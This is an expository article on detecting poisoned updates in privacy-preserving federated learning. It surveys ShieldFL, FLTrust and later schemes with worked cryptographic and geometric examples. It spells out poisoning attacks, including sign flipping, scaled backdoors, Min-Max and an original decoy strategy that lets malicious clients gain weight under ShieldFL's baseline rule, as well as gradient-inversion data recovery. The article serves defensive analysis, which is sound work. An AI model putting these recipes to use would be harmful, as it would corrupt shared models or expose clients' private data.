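# Detecting poisoned updates in encrypted federated learning by norm and direction checks

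## Federated learning, poisoned updates and why encryption hides them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. The parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts another round.

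Updates can reveal a good deal about the clients' training data, so in many designs the clients encrypt their updates. But a server that cannot read the updates cannot easily detect model poisoning, in which malicious clients send updates built to damage the shared model. Since about 2021, a family of schemes has tried to both protect the data and prevent poisoning. The servers measure the length and direction of every update while it is still encrypted, then drop or downweight the ones that look wrong. ShieldFL and PBFL, both from 2022, belong to this family.

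### One round of training

The standard way of combining updates comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which named it federated averaging, or FedAvg. Its simplest case, FedSGD, goes like this. The server sends out the current model $w_t$, which is just a long list of numbers. Client $k$ computes the gradient of its average error on its own data,

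$$g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t),$$

that is, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a small step the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, $n$ is the total over all $K$ clients, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. In full FedAvg, a client takes several local steps before sending its update, which is the total change over those steps. Despite this difference, "gradient" and "update" mostly refer to the same vector in the literature on encrypted checks.

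The weights $n_k/n$ already require some trust, because the server has no good way to verify how much data a client has. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang et al., 2025) drops the weights for this reason and takes the plain mean, as many other papers do.

### What an update gives away

In a network whose first layer is fully connected, each neuron in that layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum on only if it is positive. For a single training example $x$, the gradient for the neuron's weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, where $c$ measures how strongly the error depends on that neuron. Anyone who sees both gradients can recover $x$ by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. If the weight gradient is (0.10, 0.35) and the bias gradient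 is 0.5, the input was (0.2, 0.7).

Real gradients average over a batch, so the division works only at neurons that a single example activates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get past this limit by subtracting each recovered example from the gradient. This leaves some other neuron with only one unrecovered example, and the process repeats. A server that only observes honest training recovers 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with their labels, from one round of FedSGD.

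That result needs a fully connected first layer, which most modern image models don't have. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied the other main kind of attack, in which the server guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the client's. For modern image classifiers and object detectors, they judge reconstruction improbable even from a single-image batch, provided the server follows the protocol and has no learned model of what the clients' data look like. The danger therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

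The risk of such attacks still matters to anyone deciding whether to use federated learning. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their reassuring findings on images apply to other kinds of data. Encrypting the updates is a reasonable precaution in such a case.

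### What one client can do to an average

The averaging step is fragile in a way that has nothing to do with privacy. Distributed computing calls a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed linear combination of updates survives even one such participant. The proof takes a line. Suppose the server averages $n$ updates and the attacker, client $n$, wants the average to equal some vector $U$. It sends

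$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i,$$

the honest updates cancel, and the server is left with exactly $U$. With nine honest clients all sending (1, 0), an attacker who wants the model to move the opposite way sends (−19, 0), and the average comes out as (−1, 0).

To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker has to know what every other client sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. A rough guess would also do a lot of damage, because one very long vector can outweigh nine short ones. Blanchard and colleagues also note that the server could cancel the attack by giving the attacker's update a weight of zero, if it knew which client was the attacker.

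Robust aggregation rules are designed to find that client. Krum, the rule proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, computes for each update the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate, and keeps only the update with the smallest sum. Other rules take the median of each coordinate or, like FLTrust, compare each update's direction with a gradient that the server computes on its own trusted data. Almost any of these rules would catch (−19, 0) in the example above, because it is nineteen times too long and points backwards. But all of them operate on the individual updates.

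### Why encryption gets in the way

Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the key compute on hidden values. The Paillier scheme is the usual first example, and it works even with absurdly small numbers. To encrypt $m$, a client picks a random $r$ and computes $(N+1)^m \cdot r^N \bmod N^2$, where $N$ is a product of two primes. Let $N = 15$, so that all results are remainders on division by 225. With $r = 2$ the number 2 encrypts to 158, and with $r = 7$ the number 3 encrypts to 28. Multiply the two ciphertexts and take the remainder: 158 × 28 leaves 149. The holder of the key decrypts 149 and gets 5, the sum of 2 and 3, although whoever did the multiplication saw neither number. (A serious key has an $N$ of around 3,072 bits.)

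This suits averaging, since the server can add up updates it cannot read, but it makes poisoned updates hard to filter out. Encrypting the number 2 a second time, with $r = 4$, gives the ciphertext 94, which bears no visible relation to 158. The randomness is there so that nobody can tell whether two ciphertexts hide equal, similar or very different values. An encrypted −19 therefore looks like an encrypted 1, and the server adds it in with the rest. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2022) call this encrypted model poisoning in *ShieldFL*. The attacker gets past the existing defences by following the protocol and encrypting its update like everyone else.

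Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe privacy and defence against poisoning as conflicting goals, because privacy methods try to make clients' data indistinguishable, while the defences need to distinguish it. Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, goes further and says that needing readable updates directly contradicts the purpose of private federated learning.

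Calling encryption and filtering contradictory seems a bit strong, because a filter based on length and direction needs only two numbers about each update, which may have millions of coordinates. If the servers can compute those two numbers under encryption and decrypt nothing else, they can filter updates while learning comparatively little about each client's data. They still learn something, because a similarity score is information about that data.

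Checking the length and direction of an encrypted update is hard because both checks require multiplying encrypted numbers together. A squared length is a sum of squares, and the usual measure of direction is a sum of products. Paillier can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. Schemes built on Paillier therefore need another way to compute the products, and they usually add a second server to do it. CKKS, a later scheme based on lattices, can add and multiply whole encrypted vectors at once, but it introduces small rounding errors.

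### The two-server round

ShieldFL and the repair of it that Wu and colleagues propose share the same overall procedure.

1. A key centre generates a public key, which everyone uses to encrypt, and a secret key, which it splits into shares. One pair of shares goes to the two servers, so that neither can decrypt alone. Further pairs link the first server with each client.
2. Each client trains on its own data, writes its gradient as one long vector $g_i$, and normalises it, meaning that it divides the vector by its own length so that the new length is 1. It encrypts the result and sends it to the first server.
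3. The servers check the length. A malicious client can encrypt whatever it likes, so the first server can't take the normalisation on trust. Together the two servers compute the squared length, and an update whose result is not 1 fails.
4. The servers check the direction by computing the cosine of the angle between the update and a reference vector, such as the combined update of the previous round. The cosine is $\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, and for vectors of length 1 it is just $a \cdot b$: multiply matching coordinates and add. This is the other reason for normalising, because it saves a division that would be painful under encryption.
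5. The first server turns the cosines into weights and forms the weighted sum of the encrypted updates. The weights are ordinary readable numbers by now, so even Paillier is up to this step.
6. The first server partly decrypts the sum for each client, and the client finishes the job with its own share. The clients then take the model step themselves, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_\Sigma$, where $g_\Sigma$ is the weighted sum.

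In steps 3 and 4, the second server decrypts some values. The first server masks these values beforehand by adding random numbers to them, then removes the mask's effect from the answer it gets back. Choosing a mask that keeps the answer correct while ensuring the second server learns nothing useful is difficult, and ShieldFL got it wrong.

This setup assumes that clients may be malicious and send anything. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allow the attacker to control just under half of them. The servers are assumed to be semi-honest, which means that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they handle. They are also assumed to be non-colluding, meaning that they never pool their keys or data. Privacy depends mostly on this second assumption, since two servers that combine their shares can decrypt every update, and the cryptography doesn't prevent them from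 doing so. Clients must also trust the key centre, because it once held the whole secret key.

Wu and colleagues also consider a server that actively cheats. They argue that the updates stay private as long as the other server does not collude with it, but concede that the cheating server can tamper with the computation, so nobody can be sure that the filter ran properly.

Some designs use a single server to avoid the risk of collusion between servers. Zhang and colleagues object that the clients then have to carry out the heavy private computation among themselves, which is demanding for a phone.

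### A short chronology, and two meanings of PBFL

Liu and colleagues published PEFL in August 2021 and presented it as the first scheme to detect poisoning in encrypted updates. It uses two semi-honest servers and compares each update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates. ShieldFL, published in April 2022, gives its two servers separate shares of the decryption key and compares update directions by cosine similarity. *Privacy-preserving Byzantine-robust federated learning via blockchain systems*, published by Miao and colleagues in August 2022, also uses cosine similarity but relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a small trusted "root" dataset and a blockchain that keeps the process open to inspection.

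In January 2023, a short journal comment showed that one of PEFL's two servers could work out every client's unencrypted gradient. Hardly anyone seemed to have noticed, so Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024) posted it again the following year as *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*. By then PEFL had 206 citations, and several later papers had adopted its flawed constructions. Wu, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *On the Security of "LSFL"*, showed the same problem in LSFL, a two-server scheme that splits updates into random-looking shares instead of encrypting them. Wu and colleagues broke ShieldFL in their 2025 preprint, and Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) published the journal version under the same title in January 2026.

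The newest designs have mostly moved away from encrypting everything with Paillier:

- Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, hide the updates with random masks and keep Paillier for the checks, which they run on a compressed copy of each update.
- Zhang and colleagues, in December 2025, also compress before they filter, but split each update into secret shares between two servers.
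- Lu's SRFed, from February 2026, returns to a single server and uses functional encryption, in which the key reveals only a chosen function of the hidden values.
- Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, published in July, spread the key over two or more servers, and the updates stay private as long as one of them is honest.

The name PBFL is ambiguous. Miao and colleagues coined it for their scheme, from the first words of their paper's title, and Lu uses it that way, listing PBFL next to ShieldFL as a competitor. Wu and colleagues use it for every scheme that aims at both privacy and Byzantine robustness, including ShieldFL and their own repair. Their comparison table lists eleven schemes as "PBFL" and marks eight of them as failing to protect privacy, even though the name includes "privacy-preserving". It is simplest to use PBFL only for the 2022 blockchain scheme and to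 call the class private, Byzantine-robust schemes.

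## How norms and angles expose poisoned updates

ShieldFL and similar schemes filter encrypted updates with a method that would work just as well on unencrypted ones. How well they stop an attack depends on this filter rather than the encryption. The filter is easiest to judge on unencrypted vectors.

### Why one number is not enough

An update is a vector $g = (g_1, \dots, g_d)$ with one coordinate for each of the model's $d$ parameters. Its norm is its length,

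$$\|g\| = \sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_d^2},$$

and its cosine similarity to a reference vector $r$, written $\cos(g, r)$, is the inner product $g \cdot r$ divided by both norms. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In practice the schemes check the squared norm, which saves taking a square root.

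Suppose the server trusts the direction (1, 0), and an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), which has norm 1 and cosine 0.8. An attacker flips the sign and sends (−0.8, −0.6). The cosine drops to −0.8, but the norm is still 1, so a server that checks only norms accepts the update.

Checking only the direction fails too. The update (0.6, −0.8) has norm 1 and a fairly high cosine of 0.6. Multiplying it by 6 gives (3.6, −4.8), which has norm 6 and a cosine of 3.6/6, still 0.6. If four honest clients each send (0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.76, 0.32) with the unscaled attack and (1.36, −0.48) with the scaled one. Scaling makes the second coordinate of the average move the wrong way, but a direction check can't detect this because the cosine is unchanged.

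Nie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, make the same argument for Euclidean distance, $\|g - r\|$. Distance depends on both length and direction, but a distance limit alone can't reliably exclude backward updates. For example, if the reference is (1, 0), an honest update of length 1 at 70 degrees to it is 1.15 away, while the short backward update (−0.1, 0) is only 1.1 away. Any limit loose enough to accept the honest update also accepts the backward one. Nie and colleagues therefore accept a client's model only if its distance to a reference model is below one threshold and its cosine is above another.

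Some private schemes still leave out the norm calculation because it takes a lot of computation on encrypted numbers. Qin and colleagues criticise three of them. SAMFL lets each client compute and report its own norm, so a malicious client can lie. Qin and colleagues consider DefendFL vulnerable to poisoning because it uses only the cosine, and RFed because it uses only the inner product $g \cdot r$. The inner product is especially weak on its own because an attacker can raise its score just by sending a longer vector.

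### Normalising first

The simplest way to deal with length is to remove it. If every client divides its update by its own norm, (3.6, −4.8) goes back to being (0.6, −0.8), and the attacker has only the direction left to play with. The cosine is then just the inner product, 0.6 × 1 + (−0.8) × 0 = 0.6. (Distance becomes redundant as well, because $\|g - r\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(g, r)$ for vectors of length 1.)

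Using the inner product as the cosine is only safe if the updates have length 1. Suppose a server uses inner products as weights, and an attacker submits (3.6, −4.8) without dividing it by its length, 6. The server computes a "cosine" of 3.6, which is six times too large, and uses it to weight a vector that is also six times too long. The attacker then has 36 times the influence it should. The encrypted schemes therefore require a norm check before they compare directions.

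Normalising discards the information in an update's length. A client whose data the model already fits well has a short gradient that may be mostly noise, and normalising stretches it to the same length as everyone else's. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) want this effect in *FLTrust*, arguing that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so enlarging them helps to reduce the influence of poisoned ones. Their scheme rescales updates to the length of a gradient the server computes, which normally shrinks as training settles. ShieldFL fixes the length at 1, so shrinking the steps depends mainly on lowering the learning rate.

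Even together, the norm and angle give little information about a vector with a million coordinates. Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) point out in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* that models with very different parameters can score the same on both.

### The attacks

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. A targeted attacker instead tries to make it give a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs and behave normally on the rest.

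In sign flipping, the client computes an honest update $g$ and sends $-g$. In a Gaussian noise attack, it sends random numbers drawn from a bell curve. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) defines both attacks this way. Sign flipping is the easiest case for a direction check, because it turns a cosine of 0.8 into −0.8. Noise centred on zero usually gives a cosine near zero, because in high dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to any fixed one. For a model with $d$ parameters, the cosine is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.001 for a million parameters.

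In label flipping, the client changes the labels on its training examples before training, leaves the inputs alone, and then trains as usual. It doesn't need to control the training software (*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, 2026). The resulting update is a real gradient for the wrong task, so its norm may not stand out, and its direction shifts only as far as the wrong labels pull it.

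A backdoor is a targeted attack in which a client adds training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small logo, all labelled with the answer the attacker wants. Averaging would dilute the effect, so the client multiplies its update by a factor much larger than 1. Cao and colleagues call the combination the Scaling attack. Normalising the update undoes the multiplication but leaves the backdoor in place. If most of the client's data are honest, its update points mostly the same way as honest updates, so its cosine similarity may look normal.

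Other attacks are designed to stay within the normal spread of honest updates. Little Is Enough takes the average honest update and shifts each coordinate by $z$ standard deviations. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of such attacks, gives the usual formula for $z$, which depends on the number of clients and how many of them are malicious. For 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the formula gives $z \approx 0.25$. A typical honest update is about one standard deviation from the average in each coordinate, so the poisoned update is about four times closer to the average. Both checks are therefore unlikely to single it out. The damage comes from several malicious clients pushing in the same direction over many rounds.

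Min-Max and Min-Sum push as far as the honest spread allows. The attacker sends $g_m = \bar g + \gamma p$, where $\bar g$ is the honest average and $p$ is a harmful direction of length 1, and makes $\gamma$ as large as possible. Min-Max keeps the poisoned update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \|g_m - g_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|g_i - g_j\|.$$

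Min-Sum limits the total squared distance instead:

$$\sum_i \|g_m - g_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|g_i - g_j\|^2.$$

Suppose three honest clients send updates of length 1 at −45, 0 and 45 degrees, so that their average is (0.80, 0), and a Min-Max attacker pushes straight backwards, with $p = (-1, 0)$. The attacker must stay within 1.41 of every honest update, because that is the largest distance between any two of them, so it can go as far as (−0.41, 0). This update looks ordinary under a rule based on distances. But after normalisation it is (−1, 0), with a cosine of −1, so a direction check catches it as easily as a sign flip. An attacker who knows about the direction check would choose a different $p$.

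If the honest updates lie closer together, at −30, 0 and 30 degrees, the same calculation leaves the attacker at (0, 0), which does almost nothing. This probably explains a finding in *FedReview* (2024), which describes Min-Max and Min-Sum as mostly an honest update multiplied by a tuned factor. It reports that in practical federated learning this factor is so small that the attacks fail even when the server has no defence. Both attacks remain standard tests, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* still used them in September 2026, but withstanding Min-Max may be only weak evidence that a scheme is robust.

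The attacks that matter most for judging a defence are the ones tailored to it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats the search for a poisoned update as an optimisation problem. Let $g$ be the aggregate without an attack, $g'$ the aggregate with one, and $s$ the list of signs (plus or minus) of $g$'s coordinates. The attacker chooses its updates to maximise

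$$s \cdot (g - g'),$$

that is, to drag the aggregate as far as possible against the way it would have moved. Since $g'$ depends on the aggregation rule, each rule gets its own attack. The version for Krum looks for a harmful update that Krum will select as the most central one. If the search fails, it adds more crafted updates, as *SoK* explains, which helps because Krum favours updates with close neighbours.

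Several of these attacks require knowledge of the honest clients' updates. Encryption hides those updates from malicious clients as well as from the server, so the attacker has to estimate them from what its own clients would have sent if they were honest. The attacker can still read the previous round's aggregate, because every client decrypts it to update its model.

### A reference from trusted data

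A cosine means nothing until someone chooses the vector to compare with. In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and computes its own update $g_0$ from it every round. About 100 examples can be enough. For digit recognition, Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label some digits, and they mention that Google has its employees type on its keyboard app to create such a set. Each client's update $g_i$ then gets a trust score,

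$$TS_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)),$$

and the server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ before it takes the weighted average:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i \cdot \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i.$$

Taking the maximum with 0 removes every update that points away from the reference. The average also excludes the server's own update, which would always have a trust score of 1. Cao and colleagues worry that this update would outweigh those of honest clients if the root data were slightly unrepresentative.

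The formula limits how far an attacker can turn the aggregate. With lengths measured in units of $\|g_0\|$, an attacker at an angle $\varphi$ below 90 degrees to $g_0$ contributes a vector of length $\cos\varphi$. Its component along $g_0$ is $\cos^2\varphi$, which is never negative, so no single update can push directly against the reference, and an attacker can turn the aggregate only by pushing sideways. If six honest clients agree exactly with $g_0$ and four attackers work together, the attackers can turn the aggregate by at most about 14.5 degrees, by sending updates at 52 degrees to the reference. With a plain average of normalised updates, they could turn it by 42 degrees.

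Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best possible one, for any number of malicious clients. The bound shrinks towards a fixed limit, which gets smaller as the root dataset grows. The proof assumes a strongly convex error function (roughly, a single bowl with one lowest point), which neural networks don't have. It also assumes that the clients' data and the root data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover non-IID data, where client datasets follow different distributions. Cao and colleagues test FLTrust against an attack built for it, using the 2019 optimisation approach and giving the attacker full knowledge of the system. The attacker searches only over directions, because rescaling makes lengths irrelevant.

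This method depends on $g_0$, the server's gradient on the root data. If the root data miss something that many clients have, $g_0$ is biased and the server will give honest clients lower scores. The server also needs unencrypted data for the task, which may be hard to get when the data are too sensitive to share. Where such data exist, a trusted gradient is the stronger choice, and Qin and colleagues adopt FLTrust's rule over ShieldFL's for its robustness. A trusted gradient also works well with encryption, because it can stay unencrypted and Paillier can multiply encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones.

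### Using the previous round instead

A server without trusted data has to take its reference from the training process itself. The previous round's aggregate is an obvious candidate because it is already available and, if most clients were honest, should point in roughly the right direction. However, an attack that succeeds in one round skews the reference for the next, and every malicious client knows the reference in advance.

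Whether a low cosine suggests poisoning depends on the reference vector. *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (2023) compares the last layer of each update with the last layer of the current global model. This cosine tends to fall over time in honest training. Under the attack the paper tested, the average cosine rose because the malicious updates lined up with the model's existing weights and kept the model from changing, so high similarity was the warning sign. ShieldFL compares updates with the previous aggregated update instead, and treats low similarity as the warning sign. A threshold or intuition developed for one reference therefore doesn't carry over to another.

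### ShieldFL's poisonous baseline

ShieldFL uses the previous aggregate only to pick out a suspect. In the summary that Wu and colleagues give, the first server computes the cosine between each normalised update $g_i$ and the previous aggregate. It takes the update with the lowest cosine as the poisonous baseline $g_*$, the model of what a poisoned update looks like. It then compares every update with $g_*$ and gives it the confidence

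$$co_i = 1 - \cos(g_i, g_*).$$

The server divides these confidences by their total and uses them as weights. An update identical to the baseline gets 0, one at right angles to it gets 1, and one pointing the opposite way gets 2.

The second comparison is reasonable because attackers who work together often send similar updates, so once the server has found one of them, it can find the rest. Suppose seven of ten clients send (1, 0), which matches the previous aggregate, and three send (−1, 0). One of the three becomes the baseline, all three get weight 0, and the honest clients each get weight 2. The rule completely excludes updates poisoned by plain sign flipping, at least when the honest clients agree this well.

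The rule does much less against attackers who don't resemble each other. Suppose four of ten clients send independent Gaussian noise, and the honest clients' updates have clearly positive cosines with the previous aggregate. One noise vector becomes the baseline and gets weight 0. The other three noise vectors and the honest updates are all almost at right angles to it, so they all get a weight of about 1. The rule has removed only one of the four attackers. This may not hurt accuracy much, but only because normalised noise is a fairly weak attack.

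The rule also excludes a client when nobody is attacking, because the update with the lowest cosine always gets weight 0. For example, if three honest clients send updates at 0, 20 and 40 degrees to the previous aggregate, the one at 40 degrees becomes the poisonous baseline and drops out. The one at 20 degrees gets $1 - \cos 20° = 0.06$, and the one at 0 degrees gets $1 - \cos 40° = 0.23$. After division by the total, the client at 0 degrees holds 80% of the weight and the one at 20 degrees holds 20%, even though all three updates were quite similar.

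This is a particular problem for non-IID data. A hospital that sees unusual patients will often have the least typical update, and ShieldFL will ignore it in every round where it does, even though the model may need that hospital's data. Ma and colleagues present the aggregation rule as robust for both IID and non-IID data. The rule may well keep overall accuracy up even while it excludes an unusual client.

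### Steering the baseline with a decoy

The baseline is an update that a client sent, so an attacker can try to choose it. The following example is derived from the rule above, not from a published experiment.

Let the previous aggregate point along $r = (1, 0)$. Of ten clients, seven are honest and send $r$. Two attackers send $v = (0.5, 0.87)$, which is at 60 degrees to $r$. A third malicious client, the decoy, sends $-v$. The cosines with $r$ are 1 for the honest clients, 0.5 for the attackers and −0.5 for the decoy, so the decoy becomes the poisonous baseline. The confidences are then:

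- each honest client: $1 - (-0.5) = 1.5$
- each attacker: $1 - (-1) = 2$
- the decoy: $1 - 1 = 0$

The total is 7 × 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 14.5. The two attackers hold 4/14.5 of it, or 28%, and each counts for more than an honest client.

If all three malicious clients had sent $v$, with no decoy, ShieldFL would have made one of them the baseline and given all three weight 0. In a plain average with no defence, they would have had 30% of the total weight. Using one client as a decoy therefore lets the attackers recover nearly all the weight that ShieldFL would otherwise have removed.

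The attackers can do better by turning $v$ further from $r$. The honest clients' confidence is 1 plus the cosine between $v$ and $r$, so it falls as the angle grows, while the attackers' stays at 2. Beyond about 70 degrees, the attackers hold more than 30%, so the defence helps them. At 90 degrees this version of the trick stops working, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally far from $r$ and the server might pick either as the baseline. Pushing straight backwards doesn't work either.

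The malicious clients can do this without reading anyone's encrypted update. They know $r$ and choose $v$, and all three updates have length 1 and pass the norm check. In practice the honest updates would be spread out, and with very non-IID data one of them might have a lower cosine than the decoy and replace it as the baseline. The attack is least reliable in that case, but the rule then excludes an honest client.

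FLTrust is much less exposed, because it doesn't use any client's update as its reference. If the server's trusted gradient also points along $r$, the honest clients score 1, the attackers 0.5 and the decoy 0, so the attackers hold 12.5% of the weight.

### The weights in Wu et al.'s scheme

Wu and colleagues keep ShieldFL's poisonous baseline but change what happens next. Confidence becomes a softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

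$$co_i = \frac{e^{-\cos(g_i, g_*)}}{\sum_j e^{-\cos(g_j, g_*)}}.$$

Each client also has a credit score, a smoothed record of its performance in earlier rounds. The server multiplies confidence by credit and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the weights $w_i$. It mixes these with equal weights of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of clients, in a proportion $\lambda$ that changes over a warm-up period. It then removes as outliers any clients whose weight falls below a threshold $\theta$ (Wu and colleagues give 0.05 as an example) and adjusts the credit scores for the next round. In the abstract of their journal version, Wu and colleagues describe the two scores as a trust mechanism and the removal of outliers as a defence against stealthy attacks.

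The softmax corrects ShieldFL's excessive penalty for differences in direction. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the largest confidence is at most $e^1/e^{-1} = e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. No client's confidence drops to zero at this stage. The three honest clients at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, which got 80%, 20% and 0% from ShieldFL, now get 38%, 32% and 30%.

The same limit protects attackers, so the softmax can't remove even an obvious sign flip on its own. It also doesn't counter the decoy, because the baseline is still the update with the lowest cosine. The table applies each rule to the examples above, with the previous aggregate and FLTrust's trusted gradient both set to (1, 0). The figures are shares of the total weight, calculated from the formulas.

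| Rule | Three honest clients at 0°, 20°, 40° | Seven honest, three sign-flippers: attackers' share | Seven honest, one decoy, two attackers: the two attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33%, 33%, 33% | 30% | 20% |
| FLTrust | 37%, 35%, 28% | 0% | 12.5% |
| ShieldFL | 80%, 20%, 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Wu et al., confidence only | 38%, 32%, 30% | 5% | 31% |

With equal weights, the decoy also cancels one of the two attackers' updates, so the 20% overstates the attackers' effect. ShieldFL prevents this cancellation by giving the decoy a weight of 0.

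Wu et al.'s scheme has to rely on credit and outlier removal for the rest of its defence. The threshold of 0.05 removes the three sign-flippers, which each have a confidence of about 0.02, and keeps the honest clients, which each have 0.14. But weights that add up to 1 have an average of $1/n$, which is below 0.05 when there are more than 20 clients. Fifty honest clients with equal weights would have 0.02 each, and the server would remove all of them. On confidence alone, no client could reach 0.05 once there are 142 or more, however good its update. The threshold would have to shrink as the number of clients grows.

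The written description has some smaller problems. As printed, $\lambda$ exceeds 1 before the warm-up ends, which makes one of the two mixing proportions negative. The final sum also uses the weights from before the mixing, so the mixing has no effect on it. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, but anyone reimplementing the scheme would have to guess what Wu and colleagues ran.

Strangely, the server raises the credit of the outliers it has just removed. A simpler version of the rule in the preprint instead cuts a client's credit when its confidence is low, on the grounds that such a client is more likely to be malicious. That version removes no clients, in order to suit non-IID data. The same concern could explain the rise in credit, since an honest client with unusual data will sometimes fall below the threshold and could stay there permanently without a way to recover.

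However, a malicious client can recover in the same way. In the decoy example, the decoy's confidence is 0.02, so if the server uses confidence alone, it removes the decoy and raises the decoy's credit. The two attackers' share rises slightly, to 32%. In the next round, the decoy can swap roles with one of the attackers and send $v$ with better credit than before.

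## Encrypting gradients and splitting the decryption key

The detection rules need the norms and cosines of updates that nobody is supposed to read. The encryption scheme determines how the servers can compute these values, and whether the updates stay private depends on who holds each piece of the decryption key. ShieldFL uses Paillier and Wu et al.'s scheme uses CKKS, but both split the key the same way. This split has a serious weakness because the server that receives the updates can rebuild the whole key with the help of a single client.

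### Paillier and whole numbers

A client encrypts a number $m$ with the Paillier formula given earlier, $c = (N+1)^m \cdot r^N \bmod N^2$, and a server adds hidden numbers by multiplying their ciphertexts. Qin and colleagues set out the other three operations:

- Key generation: pick two large primes $p$ and $q$, and compute $N = pq$ and $\lambda = \text{lcm}(p-1, q-1)$, the least common multiple. $N$ is public and $\lambda$ is secret.
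- Multiplication by a known number $k$: compute $c^k \bmod N^2$.
- Decryption: compute $m = L(c^\lambda \bmod N^2) \cdot \lambda^{-1} \bmod N$, where $L(u) = (u-1)/N$.

Decryption works because raising $c$ to the power $\lambda$ removes the random factor and leaves $1 + m\lambda N$. The function $L$ turns this into $m\lambda$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $m$.

In the earlier example with $N = 15$, the primes are 3 and 5, so $\lambda = \text{lcm}(2, 4) = 4$. The inverse of 4 modulo 15 is also 4, since 4 × 4 = 16 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 15. The ciphertext 158 encrypts 2. To triple the encrypted number, a server cubes 158 and reduces the result modulo 225, which gives 62. The key holder raises 62 to the fourth power modulo 225 to get 136, computes (136 − 1)/15 = 9, and multiplies by 4 to get 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

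Paillier encrypts only whole numbers from 0 to $N-1$, so the clients have to convert their gradients. *PROFL* (Zhong and Wang), a two-server scheme like ShieldFL, multiplies every coordinate by a fixed precision factor and rounds the result. With a factor of a million, 0.00123456 becomes 1235. Negative numbers have $N$ added to them, so −1235 becomes $N - 1235$, and whoever decrypts treats anything above $N/2$ as negative.

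Larger models need a larger scaling factor. A normalised update with a million coordinates has a typical coordinate of about 0.001, so multiplying by 1,000 and rounding would turn most of them into 0, 1 or −1. In ShieldFL, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the aggregation weights are also scaled to integers, so the weighted sum is multiplied by the square of the factor, which the clients have to divide out at the end. A 3,072-bit $N$ is easily large enough to hold these scaled sums.

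Encrypting each coordinate separately wastes space, because each ciphertext takes about 6,144 bits to hide a number of perhaps 20 bits.

### CKKS

CKKS works on polynomials instead of single numbers. Each polynomial has $n$ coefficients, where $n$ is the ring dimension, and each coefficient is an integer modulo $q$. Multiplication follows the rule $X^n = -1$, which keeps the polynomials from growing longer. Wu and colleagues use these steps:

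1. The key centre draws a secret key $sk$ with small coefficients. The public key is $(-a \cdot sk + e,\; a)$, where $a$ is random and $e$ is a small random error, or noise.
2. A client encodes a list of real numbers as a polynomial, multiplies it by a scaling factor $\Delta$ and rounds the coefficients. Call the result $m$.
3. To encrypt $m$, the client computes $(c_0, c_1) = (m + u \cdot pk_0 + e_0,\; u \cdot pk_1 + e_1)$, where $pk_0$ and $pk_1$ are the two halves of the public key, $u$ is a small random polynomial, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are fresh noise.
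4. To add two ciphertexts, a server adds their matching halves.
5. To decrypt, the key holder computes $c_0 + c_1 \cdot sk$, which equals $m$ plus a small error, and then divides by $\Delta$ and decodes.

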